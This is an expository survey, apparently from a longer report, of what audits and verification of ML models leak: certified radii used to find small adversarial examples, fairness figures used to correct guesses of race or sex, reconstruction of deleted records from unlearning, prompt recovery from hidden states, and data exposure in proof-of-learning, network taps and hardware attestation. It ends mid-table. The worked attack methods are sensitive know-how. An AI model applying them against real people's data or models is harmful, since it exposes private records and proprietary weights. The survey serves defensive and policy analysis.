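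An audit can use invented records, called canaries, which anyone can read because they describe no real person. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, had a language model write unusual emails, added 3,000 of them to the training data and kept another 3,000 out. They then measured how much fine-tuning raised the probability of each email. A larger rise for the included emails shows that the model leaks whether an email was in its training data. Canaries show how much a model can leak about unusual records in general, but they cannot identify which real patients are most exposed.

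### Proving that someone misused a dataset

A data owner may want to use these methods against a developer. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) describes a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training a credit model on stolen customer records. To prove it, the bank might have to show the records to an auditor, which would expose its customers again and could breach EU data protection law. Sharma may overstate the legal obstacle, because courts can examine confidential evidence under restrictions, but the bank would still have to hand over its customers' data.

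Membership inference would not settle the dispute. The bank would need to show how often its test gives a positive result for a company that did not train on its records. As Sharma notes, measuring that rate requires a comparison model trained without the bank's records, and the auditor cannot build one without knowing the rest of the training data.

A canary can provide stronger evidence. Suppose the bank invents 100 equally plausible customers, picks one at random and adds only that one to its database. If a test then ranks that customer as the most familiar of the 100 to the company's model, there is only a 1 in 100 chance that a model not trained on the database would give the same result. Using several canaries would reduce that chance further. The bank would reveal only invented people, but it must plant the canaries before the theft, and a careful thief may remove them.

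Sharma proposes a cryptographic alternative. The bank publishes a commitment to its set of records before the company trains. As in ZkAudit, the company commits to each training record and proves that it used those records to train its model. The bank then proves to the auditor whether each record the company committed to is in the bank's set. The auditor learns how many records overlap without seeing any of them.

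In a test with 4,096 training records, the protocol correctly classified every one, whether 5% or 100% came from the bank. Sharma did not test forged proofs, so this shows only that the protocol works when everyone is honest. It handles only linear and logistic regression. With 256 records and 23 facts about each, proving one training step took about 3 seconds.

A dishonest company could still defeat the protocol. The company commits to the columns of its data for the training proof, and separately to the rows for comparison with the bank's records. Nothing ensures that the two sets of commitments are to the same data, so the company could train on stolen records and present clean ones for comparison. Sharma suggests checking that both sets agree at a randomly chosen entry, but has not built this check. Even with the check, the company could change every income by 1% before training, and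 the records would no longer match the bank's.

The protocol also leaks information because its commitments to individual records have no salt, so outsiders can test guesses against them. Sharma proposes adding random values, but the bank's and the company's commitments to the same record would then differ, and the protocol would need another way to match them. The protocol also treats the company's final weights as public. An innocent company would have to publish its model to prove its innocence, and anyone could then use the weights to try to reconstruct its customers' records.

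## What do certificates of robustness, fairness and deletion give away?

Some audits produce a guarantee instead of a list of answers. A developer might certify that small changes to an input cannot alter the model's decision, that two groups have equal approval rates, or that a person's record no longer influences the model. Even a short, true guarantee can help someone who already knows something about the model or the people in its data learn more.

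### Certified radii

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong answer. A robustness certificate rules out adversarial examples close to one input. It states a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input alters the prediction. For images, a common measure of distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes to the pixels.

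One way to obtain a certificate is randomised smoothing. The service makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and returns the class that the model chooses most often. If the winning class gets a share *p*₁ of the votes and the runner-up gets *p*₂, the certified radius is

*r* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. The service can test only a limited number of copies, so it uses cautious estimates of the shares.

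The certified radius reassures users, but it also shows an attacker which changes are too small to work. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses this information. The attacker moves the input in the direction that narrows the gap between the top two classes, making each step slightly longer than the certified radius because a shorter one could not change the prediction. Once the prediction changes, the attacker looks up the radius around the altered input. Every point within that radius gets the same wrong prediction, so the attacker can move almost that far back towards the original and still have an adversarial example. Repeating this makes the change smaller.

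Suppose the input can move only along a line, the prediction changes 10 units from the start, and each certificate covers 60% of the true distance to that point. The first radius is 6, so the attacker moves the input to 6. The radius there is 2.4, so the next move is to 8.4. The radius is then 0.96, but the attack has a minimum step, say 2, which takes the input past the change to 10.4. The radius at 10.4 is 0.24, so the attacker can move back to 10.16 without the prediction changing back, and from there to about 10.06.

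Cullen and colleagues tested the attack on image classifiers for three standard datasets and compared it with attacks that ignore certificates. They report that the attack found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks and cut the median size of the change to the image by more than 10%. Smaller changes are harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the attack produced the smallest change for 87% of the images at the lower noise level. It took about half a second per image, compared with about two seconds for the closest competing attack.

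The results on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, were more mixed. The median change at the lower noise level fell from 2.05 to 1.14, but the new attack succeeded on only 63% of images, compared with 82% for the older method. The medians include only successful attacks, so some of the improvement may come from leaving out difficult images.

None of these attacks broke a certificate, because every adversarial example lay outside the certified radius around the original image. The altered image can also have a certificate of its own. *Position* (2025) points out that a certificate measures only the distance to the nearest possible change of class, not whether someone has already tampered with the input.

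Cullen and colleagues conclude that developers should keep certificates highly confidential. Developers should also withhold the vote shares, because anyone who has them and knows σ can calculate the radius. The service would then return only the predicted class. Keeping σ secret is not enough, since the attack still beat competing attacks when it used an estimated σ.

This advice may overstate how much publishing certificates helps an attacker. The experiments assume that the attacker can calculate gradients. Someone with that access often has the weights too, and can compute the certificates herself. A customer who sees only answers and radii would first have to estimate the gradients or train a substitute model. Cullen and colleagues consider this feasible, but they did not measure how much a published radius would help such a customer. The attack also needs a new radius at every step,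 which a service would supply if it returned one with each prediction. An audit report that gives only the average radius would not be enough.

### Certificates and training data

Certificates can also help with membership inference. Developers often make a model certifiable by training it to keep its predictions stable around each training example. This stability may not extend to new examples, so a strong certificate can suggest that the input was in the training data.

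Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested this in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, using a model that recognises 38 people's faces. For each photograph, they calculated the lowest confidence in the correct name that any small change could cause, and guessed that photographs with a high value came from the training data. With equal numbers of training and other photographs, they were right 76.05% of the time. When they used ordinary confidence scores instead, they were right 60.45% of the time on the same model and 55.85% on a model without robust training. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the first attack's margin over guessing was about 4.5 times the margin on the model without robust training.

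Even a yes-or-no certificate would have revealed nearly as much. The model was certifiably correct on 89.58% of the training photographs but only 36.77% of the others. Someone who guessed that every photograph with a certificate came from the training data, and that the rest did not, would also be right about 76% of the time. Calculating these certificates requires the model's weights, so publishing the certificates would give outsiders evidence they could not easily produce themselves.

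The leak depends on how well the model fits its training data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, certifiable training did not make membership inference easier. The best attack on a certifiable model was right 52.67% of the time, compared with 57.12% for the ordinary model. The certifiable model had not learned its training pictures very well. It was certifiably correct on 79.20% of them and on 74.17% of pictures it had not seen, which left little difference for an attack to exploit.

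Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, found a similar pattern in models without any special robust training. They compared average certified radii for six models on each of four image datasets. Training images had a larger average than non-training images in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The gap varied widely, from 0.1814 against 0.0909 for one CIFAR-10 model to 0.1036 against 0.1032 for another. Because these are averages over many images, they do not show how accurately someone could infer membership from one published radius.

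Withholding certificates would not remove this signal, because Li and Zhang's attack did not use them. It altered each image until the predicted label changed, and treated images that needed a large change as likely training data. On one CIFAR-10 model, it reached an AUC of 0.82 with 131 queries per image.

*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that certified robustness can protect privacy. Suppose a health app recommends insulin to people with a body mass index (BMI) above 32, and a user has a BMI of 35. Her certified radius is 3, because any BMI within 3 of hers gives the same recommendation. Someone who sees only the recommendation cannot tell whether her BMI is 33, 35 or 37. The paper proves that if the certificate holds with probability at least 1 − α, the observer's advantage in telling two such values apart is at most α/2.

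They also tested randomised smoothing against model inversion on a face classifier. The attack changes an image slightly and checks whether the label changes, and smoothing hides most of these small differences. The attack's success rate fell from 73% to as little as 4%. With milder smoothing, the classifier kept 98.4% accuracy and the attack succeeded 21% of the time. Differentially private training reached a similar level of protection only when accuracy fell to 61.7%. Smoothing did not protect the model from being copied through distillation.

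These findings are compatible with the earlier ones because Jin and colleagues protect the person who sends a query and the typical features of a class, whereas membership inference concerns the training records. They also assume that the service releases only labels. If the health app published the radius of 3 too, anyone who knew the threshold of 32 could add the two numbers to get the user's exact BMI.

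### Fairness figures as constraints

A fairness figure can reveal people's race, sex or age to someone who has the rest of their data. Suppose a lender gives a contractor its training data without the race column. The contractor can guess each person's race from the other columns, but some guesses will be wrong. If the lender then publishes its approval rates by race, the contractor can check whether the guesses fit those rates.

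Suppose there are ten applicants in two groups of five. The model approves six of them, and the lender certifies that both groups have the same approval rate, so each group must contain three approved applicants. The contractor's guesses put four approved applicants in group A and two in group B, so at least one guess is wrong. He moves the approved applicant he was least sure about from A to B and, to keep the groups at five, the declined applicant he was least sure about from B to A. If he picks correctly and his other guesses were right, he now has everyone in the right group.

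He could also pick the wrong people, because he can tell from the figure that the guesses contain an error but not where it is. The method works only if the wrong guesses tend to be the ones with low confidence.

Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues automated this correction in *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (2022). Their program finds the changes that make the guesses satisfy the fairness figure with the smallest total penalty, where changing a more confident guess carries a larger penalty. It needs to consider only four kinds of change, moving an approved or a declined person into or out of a group, and always starts with the least confident guess of each kind. This makes it fast enough for tens of thousands of records.

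They tested it on three datasets from US census surveys, with sex, age and race as the hidden attributes. The attacker knew every other column, the correct outcomes and the model's predictions. He also had a separate sample that included the hidden attribute, which he used to train the model that made the first guesses. For models adjusted to give equal rates of positive predictions, the results were:

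| Hidden attribute | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 81.4% | 85.8% |
| Age group | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| Race | 71.5% | 76.4% |

The training set in the race experiment had about 45,000 people, so the correction let the attacker identify the race of roughly 2,200 more of them. Most of the attacker's success still came from the other columns. Gains were much smaller when the fairness rule applied only to people with a positive true outcome, such as a high income, because the rule then gave no information about everyone else.

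Stricter fairness rules led to larger gains for the attacker, but an exact figure for an unfair model would also help. If the lender in the example reported approval rates of 80% and 40%, the contractor would know that the groups had four and two approvals, and could correct a guess of three each. Reporting only a pass or fail against a limit would again reveal less than the exact rates.

Hiding the fairness figure made little difference. When Ferry and colleagues had the attacker estimate the model's fairness on his own sample, he still identified race correctly 75.4% of the time. They also argue that differential privacy would not block the correction, since the figure describes whole groups rather than individual records. The main protection is that few outsiders have all the other columns for everyone in a training set.

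Several released figures together can reveal more than any one of them alone. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes attacks that search for a dataset consistent with everything the developer has released. For a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, the counts stored in the trees can be enough to reconstruct the training data exactly or almost exactly. Releasing several models trained on the same data increases this risk.

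If a fairness audit finds a problem, the lender may replace the model with a fairer one. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025) reports that an attacker can infer membership in the training data and hidden attributes more successfully by comparing the two models' predictions.

### Before and after a deletion

Comparing two versions of a model reveals the most when their training data differ by a single record, as can happen when a developer deletes one person's data at her request. Privacy laws in the European Union and California give people a right to deletion. Researchers use the term "machine unlearning" for removing a record's influence from a trained model. Retraining the model without the record is the most reliable method, but it is expensive for large models, so researchers have also developed approximate methods.

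A simple average shows how deleting someone's data can reveal it. If five people have a mean age of 40, their ages add up to 200. One of them asks for deletion, and the mean of the remaining four is 38, so their ages add up to 152. Neither average alone reveals anyone's age, but anyone who has both can subtract the totals and learn that the person who left is 48.

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, show that something similar works for linear regression. Suppose a model predicts savings from income, measured in tens of thousands of dollars, using one multiplier and a constant. With a certain woman in the training data, the multiplier is 0.02 higher and the constant 0.06 lower than without her. The attacker does not have the training data, but a public survey of similar people gives an average income of 4 and an average squared income of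 20. He calculates

20 × 0.02 + 4 × (−0.06) = 0.16

4 × 0.02 + 1 × (−0.06) = 0.02.

The first result is her income multiplied by an unknown factor, and the second is that factor alone. Dividing 0.16 by 0.02 gives 8, so her income is $80,000.

With more facts about each person, the same calculation recovers all of them. In general,

*C*(β⁺ − β⁻) = α*x*,

where β⁺ and β⁻ are the model's weights before and after the deletion, *C* is a table of average products between the facts, *x* is the deleted record and α is the unknown factor. The attacker estimates *C* from public data, so small errors remain. On US income data from three states, Bertran and colleagues still reconstructed deleted records almost perfectly.

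The leak in these experiments occurred even though the developer had properly deleted the record by retraining the model from scratch. Against the original models alone, a likelihood-ratio test using 64 shadow models did little better than guessing whether a person was in the training data. A person could therefore expose a fairly safe record by asking the developer to delete it.

For logistic regression, the type of model in the mortgage example, the formula is only approximate. The reconstructions were less exact, but many were close to the deleted records. Bertran and colleagues also recovered recognisable images from simple image classifiers. All these attacks need the weights of both versions of the model, but a lender that certifies scores for a small model may reveal the model's weights anyway.

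Other attacks need only the models' outputs. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether a known record had been in the old training data and was missing from the new, rather than reconstructing records. They collected both versions' confidence scores for each class and trained an attack model to recognise the differences that deletion causes. For a decision tree that performed about equally well on training data and unseen data, their attack reached an AUC of 0.89, while an ordinary membership attack on the original tree scored close to 0.5.

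For some models, an attacker can reconstruct a deleted record from the model's answers alone. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the most similar training record, so deleting a record can change the answers only for inputs near it. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) shows that an attacker who can query such a classifier before and after the deletion can recover the record completely.

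Language models have the same weakness. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) tested Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7b after exact removal of 10% of the data. Using the versions from before and after the removal together to extract the deleted text raised extraction scores by 14% to 178% compared with using the old version alone. The new version alone produced very little of the text, so testing only that version would have suggested that the deletion had worked.

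An attacker may not always need the old model. If a developer deletes a whole class, such as one person in a face recognition system, model inversion still produces typical features for the remaining classes but should fail for the deleted one. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses this difference to infer which class the developer deleted, without knowledge of the training data.

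### Proving and protecting a deletion

People who ask for deletion usually cannot see whether it happened, and *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to check, found no standard method. Some checks require the same information that makes reconstruction possible. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026), the verifier can run the models from before and after the deletion and observe their activations, but cannot see their weights. The verifier also receives the records that the developer says it removed and a matching set that it kept. If the verifier is an outside auditor, the developer therefore has to give another organisation a copy of a person's data to prove that the data is gone.

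A cryptographic proof avoids this hand-over. In the protocol from *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), the developer proves, much as in ZkAudit, that the updated model came from committed training data, and gives each person who requested deletion a proof that her record is not among those data. She can check both proofs without receiving either model. But customers can query the service before and after the update, and they would know from a public, dated certificate which two versions to compare.

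The developer can make the comparison less informative by handling several deletion requests at once. If two of the five people in the age example leave together and the mean age of the other three is 36, the attacker learns only that the two ages add up to 92. This helps less against membership inference, since Chen and colleagues found that their attack still worked when a group of records were deleted together.

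Chen and colleagues also tested four ways to limit what the service returns or what the model learns. Returning only the predicted label worked, as did differentially private training and temperature scaling, which evens out confidence scores, but returning only the highest confidence score did not. *Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that differential privacy makes the model perform worse, and instead tries to limit the extra leakage during unlearning.

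If attackers have the weights of both versions, limiting the models' answers does not help. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) found that altering or removing some of the new model's weights reduced reconstruction but also made the model less useful. According to *UnlearnShield* (2026), defences against reconstruction from gradients perform poorly here because they mainly change the size of the difference between the two models, while the attack relies on its direction. *UnlearnShield* alters the direction instead. A developer using such a defence also has to prove this alteration, because the released weights are no longer exactly those that unlearning produced.

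None of these measures can protect a record if the old model's weights are public and the developer releases an unprotected new version. People who downloaded the old weights can keep them, and each later deletion gives them another version to compare.

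## What do activations and training records disclose when used as evidence?

A verifier can check a model by repeating part of its work and comparing the results with records the developer kept, such as activations or saved copies of the weights. This takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof such as FlashProve's, which multiplies GPU time by about 72. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues report in *TOPLOC* (2025) that their method, which checks language models through their activations, added only about 0.26 milliseconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model. But these records contain the developer's or the user's secrets.

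### Activation fingerprints

TOPLOC helps customers check that a company running an openly available model hasn't secretly used a smaller model to save money or added its own instructions to their prompts. The company supplies a fingerprint of the model's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model scores possible next tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, this list has 4,096 numbers for each token. The company keeps only the 128 largest, once every 32 tokens.

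TOPLOC encodes the positions and values of 128 numbers as a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. The polynomial needs 128 coefficients of 2 bytes each, whereas storing each position and value separately would take 6 bytes per number. With 2 more bytes for decoding, the fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with about 262,000 bytes for the full hidden states.

The verifier runs the same model on the prompt and reply, finds the 128 largest numbers and compares them with the polynomial's values at the same positions. This is faster than generating the reply, because the verifier already has all the tokens and can process them together. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on training a model with the help of untrusted computers, checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the text.

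The numbers rarely match perfectly because different chips round differently. Ong and colleagues use the 128 largest numbers, which rounding affects least. Their main test counts how many of these differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size. Honest runs had at most 28 mismatches across the chips and software tested. Altered prompts caused at least 67 mismatches, and different models at least 125. With the limit set at 38, the method made no errors in these tests.

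A provider could still cheat by writing the reply with a cheap model and then running the expensive model once over the finished text to produce a valid fingerprint. *DiFR* (2025) describes another fingerprint, made by multiplying the hidden state by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. This fingerprint cannot check how the provider chose each token either.

TOPLOC also requires the verifier to have the model's weights. This is no problem for a public model, but the developer of a closed model would have to hand over the model to prove it was using that model. Giving outsiders the full hidden states instead would also leak weights. The attack by Carlini and colleagues recovers a model's last layer only up to an unknown matrix, but someone who had the scores and enough complete hidden states could calculate the layer exactly.

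### From activations back to the prompt

Hidden states also contain the user's text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in a standard language model, different prompts almost certainly produce different hidden states at the last token. If every possible setting of the weights were a point on a floor, the settings that give two particular prompts the same state would form, at most, thin lines. Randomly initialized weights have zero probability of landing on a line, and ordinary training does not move them onto one.

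The proof assumes that the developer starts with random weights, trains by gradient descent for a finite number of steps and uses smooth functions throughout the model. Rounding the weights breaks the last assumption. However, Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair in which both prompts gave the same state. They also found no matches in models with weights rounded to 4 bits.

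The result applies only to inputs made of real tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that someone who could feed arbitrary numbers into a model might find a very different input that produces nearly the same output. This limit does little to protect users' prompts, because an attacker trying to recover one needs to consider only real tokens.

Each prompt has its own hidden state, but an attacker still needs a method to recover the prompt from it. Nikolaou and colleagues built SIPIT, an algorithm that does this one token at a time. It needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position in one layer.

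Suppose the attacker has already recovered "The patient has", and the next hidden state is (0.9, −0.3). He runs the model with each possible next word and gets (0.4, 1.2) for "asthma", (0.9, −0.3) for "cancer" and (−0.5, 0.8) for "measles". The next word must be "cancer", and he repeats the process for the word after it. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a 20-token prompt, this takes at most 2.56 million tries, and SIPIT reduces the number by trying likely candidates first.

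SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average for a 20-token prompt. It also recovered all the 10-token prompts it was tested on with 4-bit versions of two larger models, taking about two minutes per prompt on Mistral 7B and nine on Llama 3.1 8B. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that data protection rules should treat stored hidden states the same way as prompts. They leave open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last hidden state alone.

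### Does a fingerprint still contain the prompt?

A TOPLOC fingerprint leaves out most of each hidden state and skips most positions. Neither Nikolaou and colleagues nor Ong and colleagues tested whether an attacker could recover a prompt from such a fingerprint.

Shortening each state may not protect it. In the example above, the largest number in each state and its position would distinguish the three words. SIPIT also tolerates errors smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates. The random matrix in *DiFR* approximately preserves distances between states. If a provider published the resulting fingerprint for every token, an attacker with the weights and the matrix might therefore be able to use the same word-by-word search.

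The skipped positions are a bigger obstacle. With one fingerprint every 32 tokens, the attacker has to guess 32 tokens before he can check any of them. Llama's vocabulary allows about 10¹⁶³ combinations, but ordinary text is predictable enough that he can rule out nearly all of them. A 258-byte fingerprint can take about 10⁶²¹ values, enough to identify the right combination. The prompt's safety would therefore depend on how hard the search is, which nobody can judge from the published error rates.

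Confirming a guess is much easier, as with an unsalted hash. TOPLOC detected added instructions as short as four tokens. An attacker who knows that an employee sent one of 1,000 standard letters to a public model could therefore run the model on each letter and see which one matches the proof.

A customer who checks her own conversation already has the text. An outside auditor who checks other people's conversations needs their prompts and replies to rerun the model, so the auditor sees the text whether or not anyone can recover it from the fingerprint. The risk of such recovery matters most if the provider publishes fingerprints or keeps them after deleting the conversations.

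### Replaying a training run

A regulator could check training runs by repeating them in full, but it would then need as much computing power as all the developers it supervised. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) propose repeating only parts of each run. Their method was meant to help developers whose models had been stolen prove that they had trained them. The developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every *k* steps, and records the settings and the data used in each step. The verifier loads a checkpoint, trains for *k* steps on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint, allowing for small rounding differences.

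The developer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it. This protects the checkpoints from rivals, but the verifier receives all of them and therefore the model. The developer can keep the training data until the verifier asks for particular batches, provided it publishes hashes of the data in advance. The expected share of the dataset that the verifier receives is

1 − (1 − *Qk*/*S*)ⁿ,

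where *S* is the number of steps in one pass through the data, *n* is the number of passes and *Q* is the number of segments checked in each pass. Suppose each pass has 1,000 steps, the developer saves a checkpoint every 10 steps and the verifier checks five segments per pass. The verifier repeats 5% of the training and, after one pass, has received 5% of the data. After 20 passes, each in a different order, it has still repeated only 5% of the training but has received about 64% of the data.

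*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adapts this approach for auditors who want to know what a model was trained on. The developer gives the verifier a training transcript containing the data, the code and the checkpoints. The verifier can repeat less of the training because a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just seen. If the developer claims to have trained on certain documents between the fifth and sixth checkpoints, the model's advantage on those documents should peak at the sixth.

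The verifier can test this on 1% of the data and repeat the training only for segments that look suspicious. The tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting the repeated segments. In experiments with a small GPT-2 model, the method exposed invented checkpoints. Retraining also revealed when a developer had secretly added code to a segment's data, equal to 5% of that data. But the method can miss small additions, so it cannot yet detect most copyright violations.

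This temporary memory fades as training continues, so a checkpoint saved just after the model was trained on a document may give stronger evidence that the document was in the training data than the finished model does. A verifier who had the checkpoints but not the data could therefore test whether the developer had trained on a particular document, and roughly when.

Weights can also help with membership inference because they make it possible to calculate how an example would change the model if training continued. *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares these changes across examples. For a model that matches images with captions, this method identified training pairs with an AUC of 0.872, while the best method using only the model's outputs reached 0.556. Access to the weights therefore sometimes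 helps more than Jebreel and Sánchez's work on membership inference suggests. In another of the paper's seven tests, however, a simple output-based method reached 0.909, close to the weight-based method's 0.927.

According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), developers will probably refuse to reveal their data, weights and settings. Choi and colleagues assume the verifier will keep these secret, and they leave stronger protection to later work. They suggest giving the verifier only hashes and sending the full records to an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

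### What a gradient reveals

A verifier who receives only checkpoints may be able to calculate gradients from the changes between them, and then some of the training data from those gradients. In ordinary gradient descent, the developer subtracts the gradient times a fixed learning rate from each weight. If the learning rate is 0.1 and a weight falls by 0.06 in one step, its gradient was 0.6.

Suppose a model with one layer computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* and trains on a single record. Let *g* be the rate at which the training error changes as the output rises. Raising *w*₁ slightly raises the output *x*₁ times as much, so the gradient for *w*₁ is *g* × *x*₁. Likewise, the gradient for *w*₂ is *g* × *x*₂. The gradient for the bias, *b*, is just *g*. If the three gradients are 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2, then *g* is 0.2 and the record is

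(0.6/0.2, 1.0/0.2) = (3, 5).

Developers normally train on a batch of records at once and average their gradients. If the batch also contains the record (1, 2), with a *g* of 0.4, that record's gradients are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4. The averages for the two records are then 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3. Dividing as before gives about (1.67, 3), a mixture that matches neither record. Someone who knew the weights and one of the records could subtract that record's contribution and recover the other.

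Depth also makes reconstruction harder. The division recovers only the input to the layer whose gradients the attacker uses. For the first layer, this input is the training record, but for later layers it is a set of activations that the attacker still has to invert. Language models mix the gradients further because they apply the same weights to every token, so a text of 1,000 tokens behaves much like a batch of 1,000 records.

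Checkpoints are also usually many steps apart. In the main experiment by Choi and colleagues, the developer saved one every 1,000 steps, and each step used 491,520 tokens. The difference between neighbouring checkpoints therefore combined the effects of nearly half a billion tokens. Wider spacing hides individual records better, but the verifier has to repeat longer segments and needs more of the training data for each segment.

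### Checking training through the network

Large training runs use many chips, which send each other activations and gradients. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes network taps between servers that would log random samples of this traffic. Anyone who could read the logs would see pieces of the model's internal state.

An observer can learn a lot about AI training from network traffic without reading its contents. In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) used only details of each transfer, such as its start time, duration and size and which machines it connected. With one minute of this data and a map of which chips shared a server, they identified every training job and how it divided the work between servers. They also reconstructed the timing of training steps to within 0.3%. They built the system to help a cloud company find faults, but the company's customers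 normally keep these details of their training private.

Message sizes could also reveal a model's hidden width, which OpenAI keeps secret for some of its models. When servers hold different layers, one server sends the next a list of activations for each token, and the length of this list is the hidden width. In Llama 3.1 405B the width is 16,384, so a message covering 2,048 tokens at 2 bytes per number is about 67 megabytes. An observer who knew the number of tokens could calculate the width from the message's size, even if the message were encrypted.

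*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording only the traffic that enters or leaves a data centre. A device at the boundary hashes the traffic and sends the hashes to the verifier. Optical splitters give the developer a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the developer can check that no other information gets out. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the developer must send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation without showing the verifier the data. If the developer misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of detecting it.

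This design does not record traffic inside the data centre, so it does not expose how the developer divides training between servers. It also cannot directly detect a secret training run, and can only make it hard to send the results out through the monitored cables.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, also propose monitoring the traffic between servers. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the starting weights, the dataset and a full specification of each training step. During training, it publishes commitments to the activations while taps hash the traffic. The auditor later chooses steps at random, and the developer proves in zero knowledge that the specified calculation produces both the committed values and the observed traffic. Without the taps, the developer could commit to consistent values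 from a training run it never carried out.

The auditor never receives the specification, weights or activations, but does see the length of the training run and can infer the number of layers from the commitments. The tap hashes traffic with a secret key, which prevents guessing just as a secret salt does. However, in the version Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues prefer, the auditor owns the tap, which has to read the raw traffic to hash it. The developer's secrets are therefore safe only if the auditor cannot obtain the key or the raw traffic from its own device. The proposal does not solve the problem of a compromised tap.

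Nobody has built the full system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a deployable prototype would take about three years. They say no one has yet proved a full language model's gradient calculations in zero knowledge using the floating-point arithmetic that chips perform. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, mixture-of-experts models or traffic between chips in the same server.

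## Does hardware attestation keep a model secret?

Choi and colleagues suggested keeping full training records in an isolated computer cluster that the developer and the verifier both trust. A trusted execution environment is meant to provide such a place inside an ordinary server. The processor encrypts the protected memory and withholds the keys from the operating system and the machine's owner. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, while Intel's older SGX protects part of a single program.

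### From measurement to key

Suppose a lender wants to run its model on a cloud company's server without letting the company copy it. The lender uploads the encrypted weights and keeps the key. When the server starts, its chip computes a hash of the software being loaded, called a measurement. The lender then sends the server a single-use random number. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, a public key that the protected software has just generated, and the random number, which shows that the report is new.

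The lender checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the chip's certificate is still valid and that the measurement is on its list of approved software. If all three checks pass, it encrypts the key that unlocks the weights with the public key from the report, so that only the protected software can read it. If an administrator had added a line of code that saved the weights to disk, the measurement would have been different and the lender would have withheld the key.

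A large model also needs a protected GPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, examined Nvidia's H100, which offers this protection only together with a processor feature such as TDX or SEV-SNP. The GPU signs its own report of 64 measurement records, which the verifier compares with values Nvidia publishes.

A measurement identifies software but does not show that it is safe. An approved program that can export the weights can still export them after the check, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* points out.

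A forged attestation can also do more damage than a forged proof. A lender that proves its model's fairness never sends the weights anywhere, so a forged proof would only mislead the examiner. In the cloud example, the signed report unlocks the weights, so anyone who can forge a report can obtain them.

### What an honest attestation reveals

The verifier needs most of the attestation report, but the same information can help an attacker. For example, the verifier uses driver and firmware versions to reject software with known flaws, and an attacker can use them to choose which flaws to try.

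The measurement is of little use to a verifier who doesn't know which software it represents. If the lender publishes its serving software so that outsiders can rebuild it and compare hashes, attackers can also search the code for bugs. If the lender keeps the software private, outsiders can still see when the measurement changes and conclude that something has been updated. A report that includes a plain hash of the weights also lets people test guesses about which model is running, as with any unsalted commitment.

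Attestations can also identify individual machines. Each Nvidia GPU has a permanent identity certificate. Intel's standard attestations include an identifier for each processor, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual. Two customers who compared attestations could discover that they share a server, and someone who collected many attestations could estimate how many servers a provider uses. The verifier also uses an Nvidia service to check that the GPU's certificates are still valid, so Nvidia could learn when someone is checking a particular GPU.

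A provider could limit these disclosures by having a trusted service read the full report and pass on only whether the machine is acceptable. The verifier would then have to trust that service as well as the chip maker.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that used a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory.

| Attack | Type of memory | Protection broken | Cost of equipment |
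|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | under €50 |
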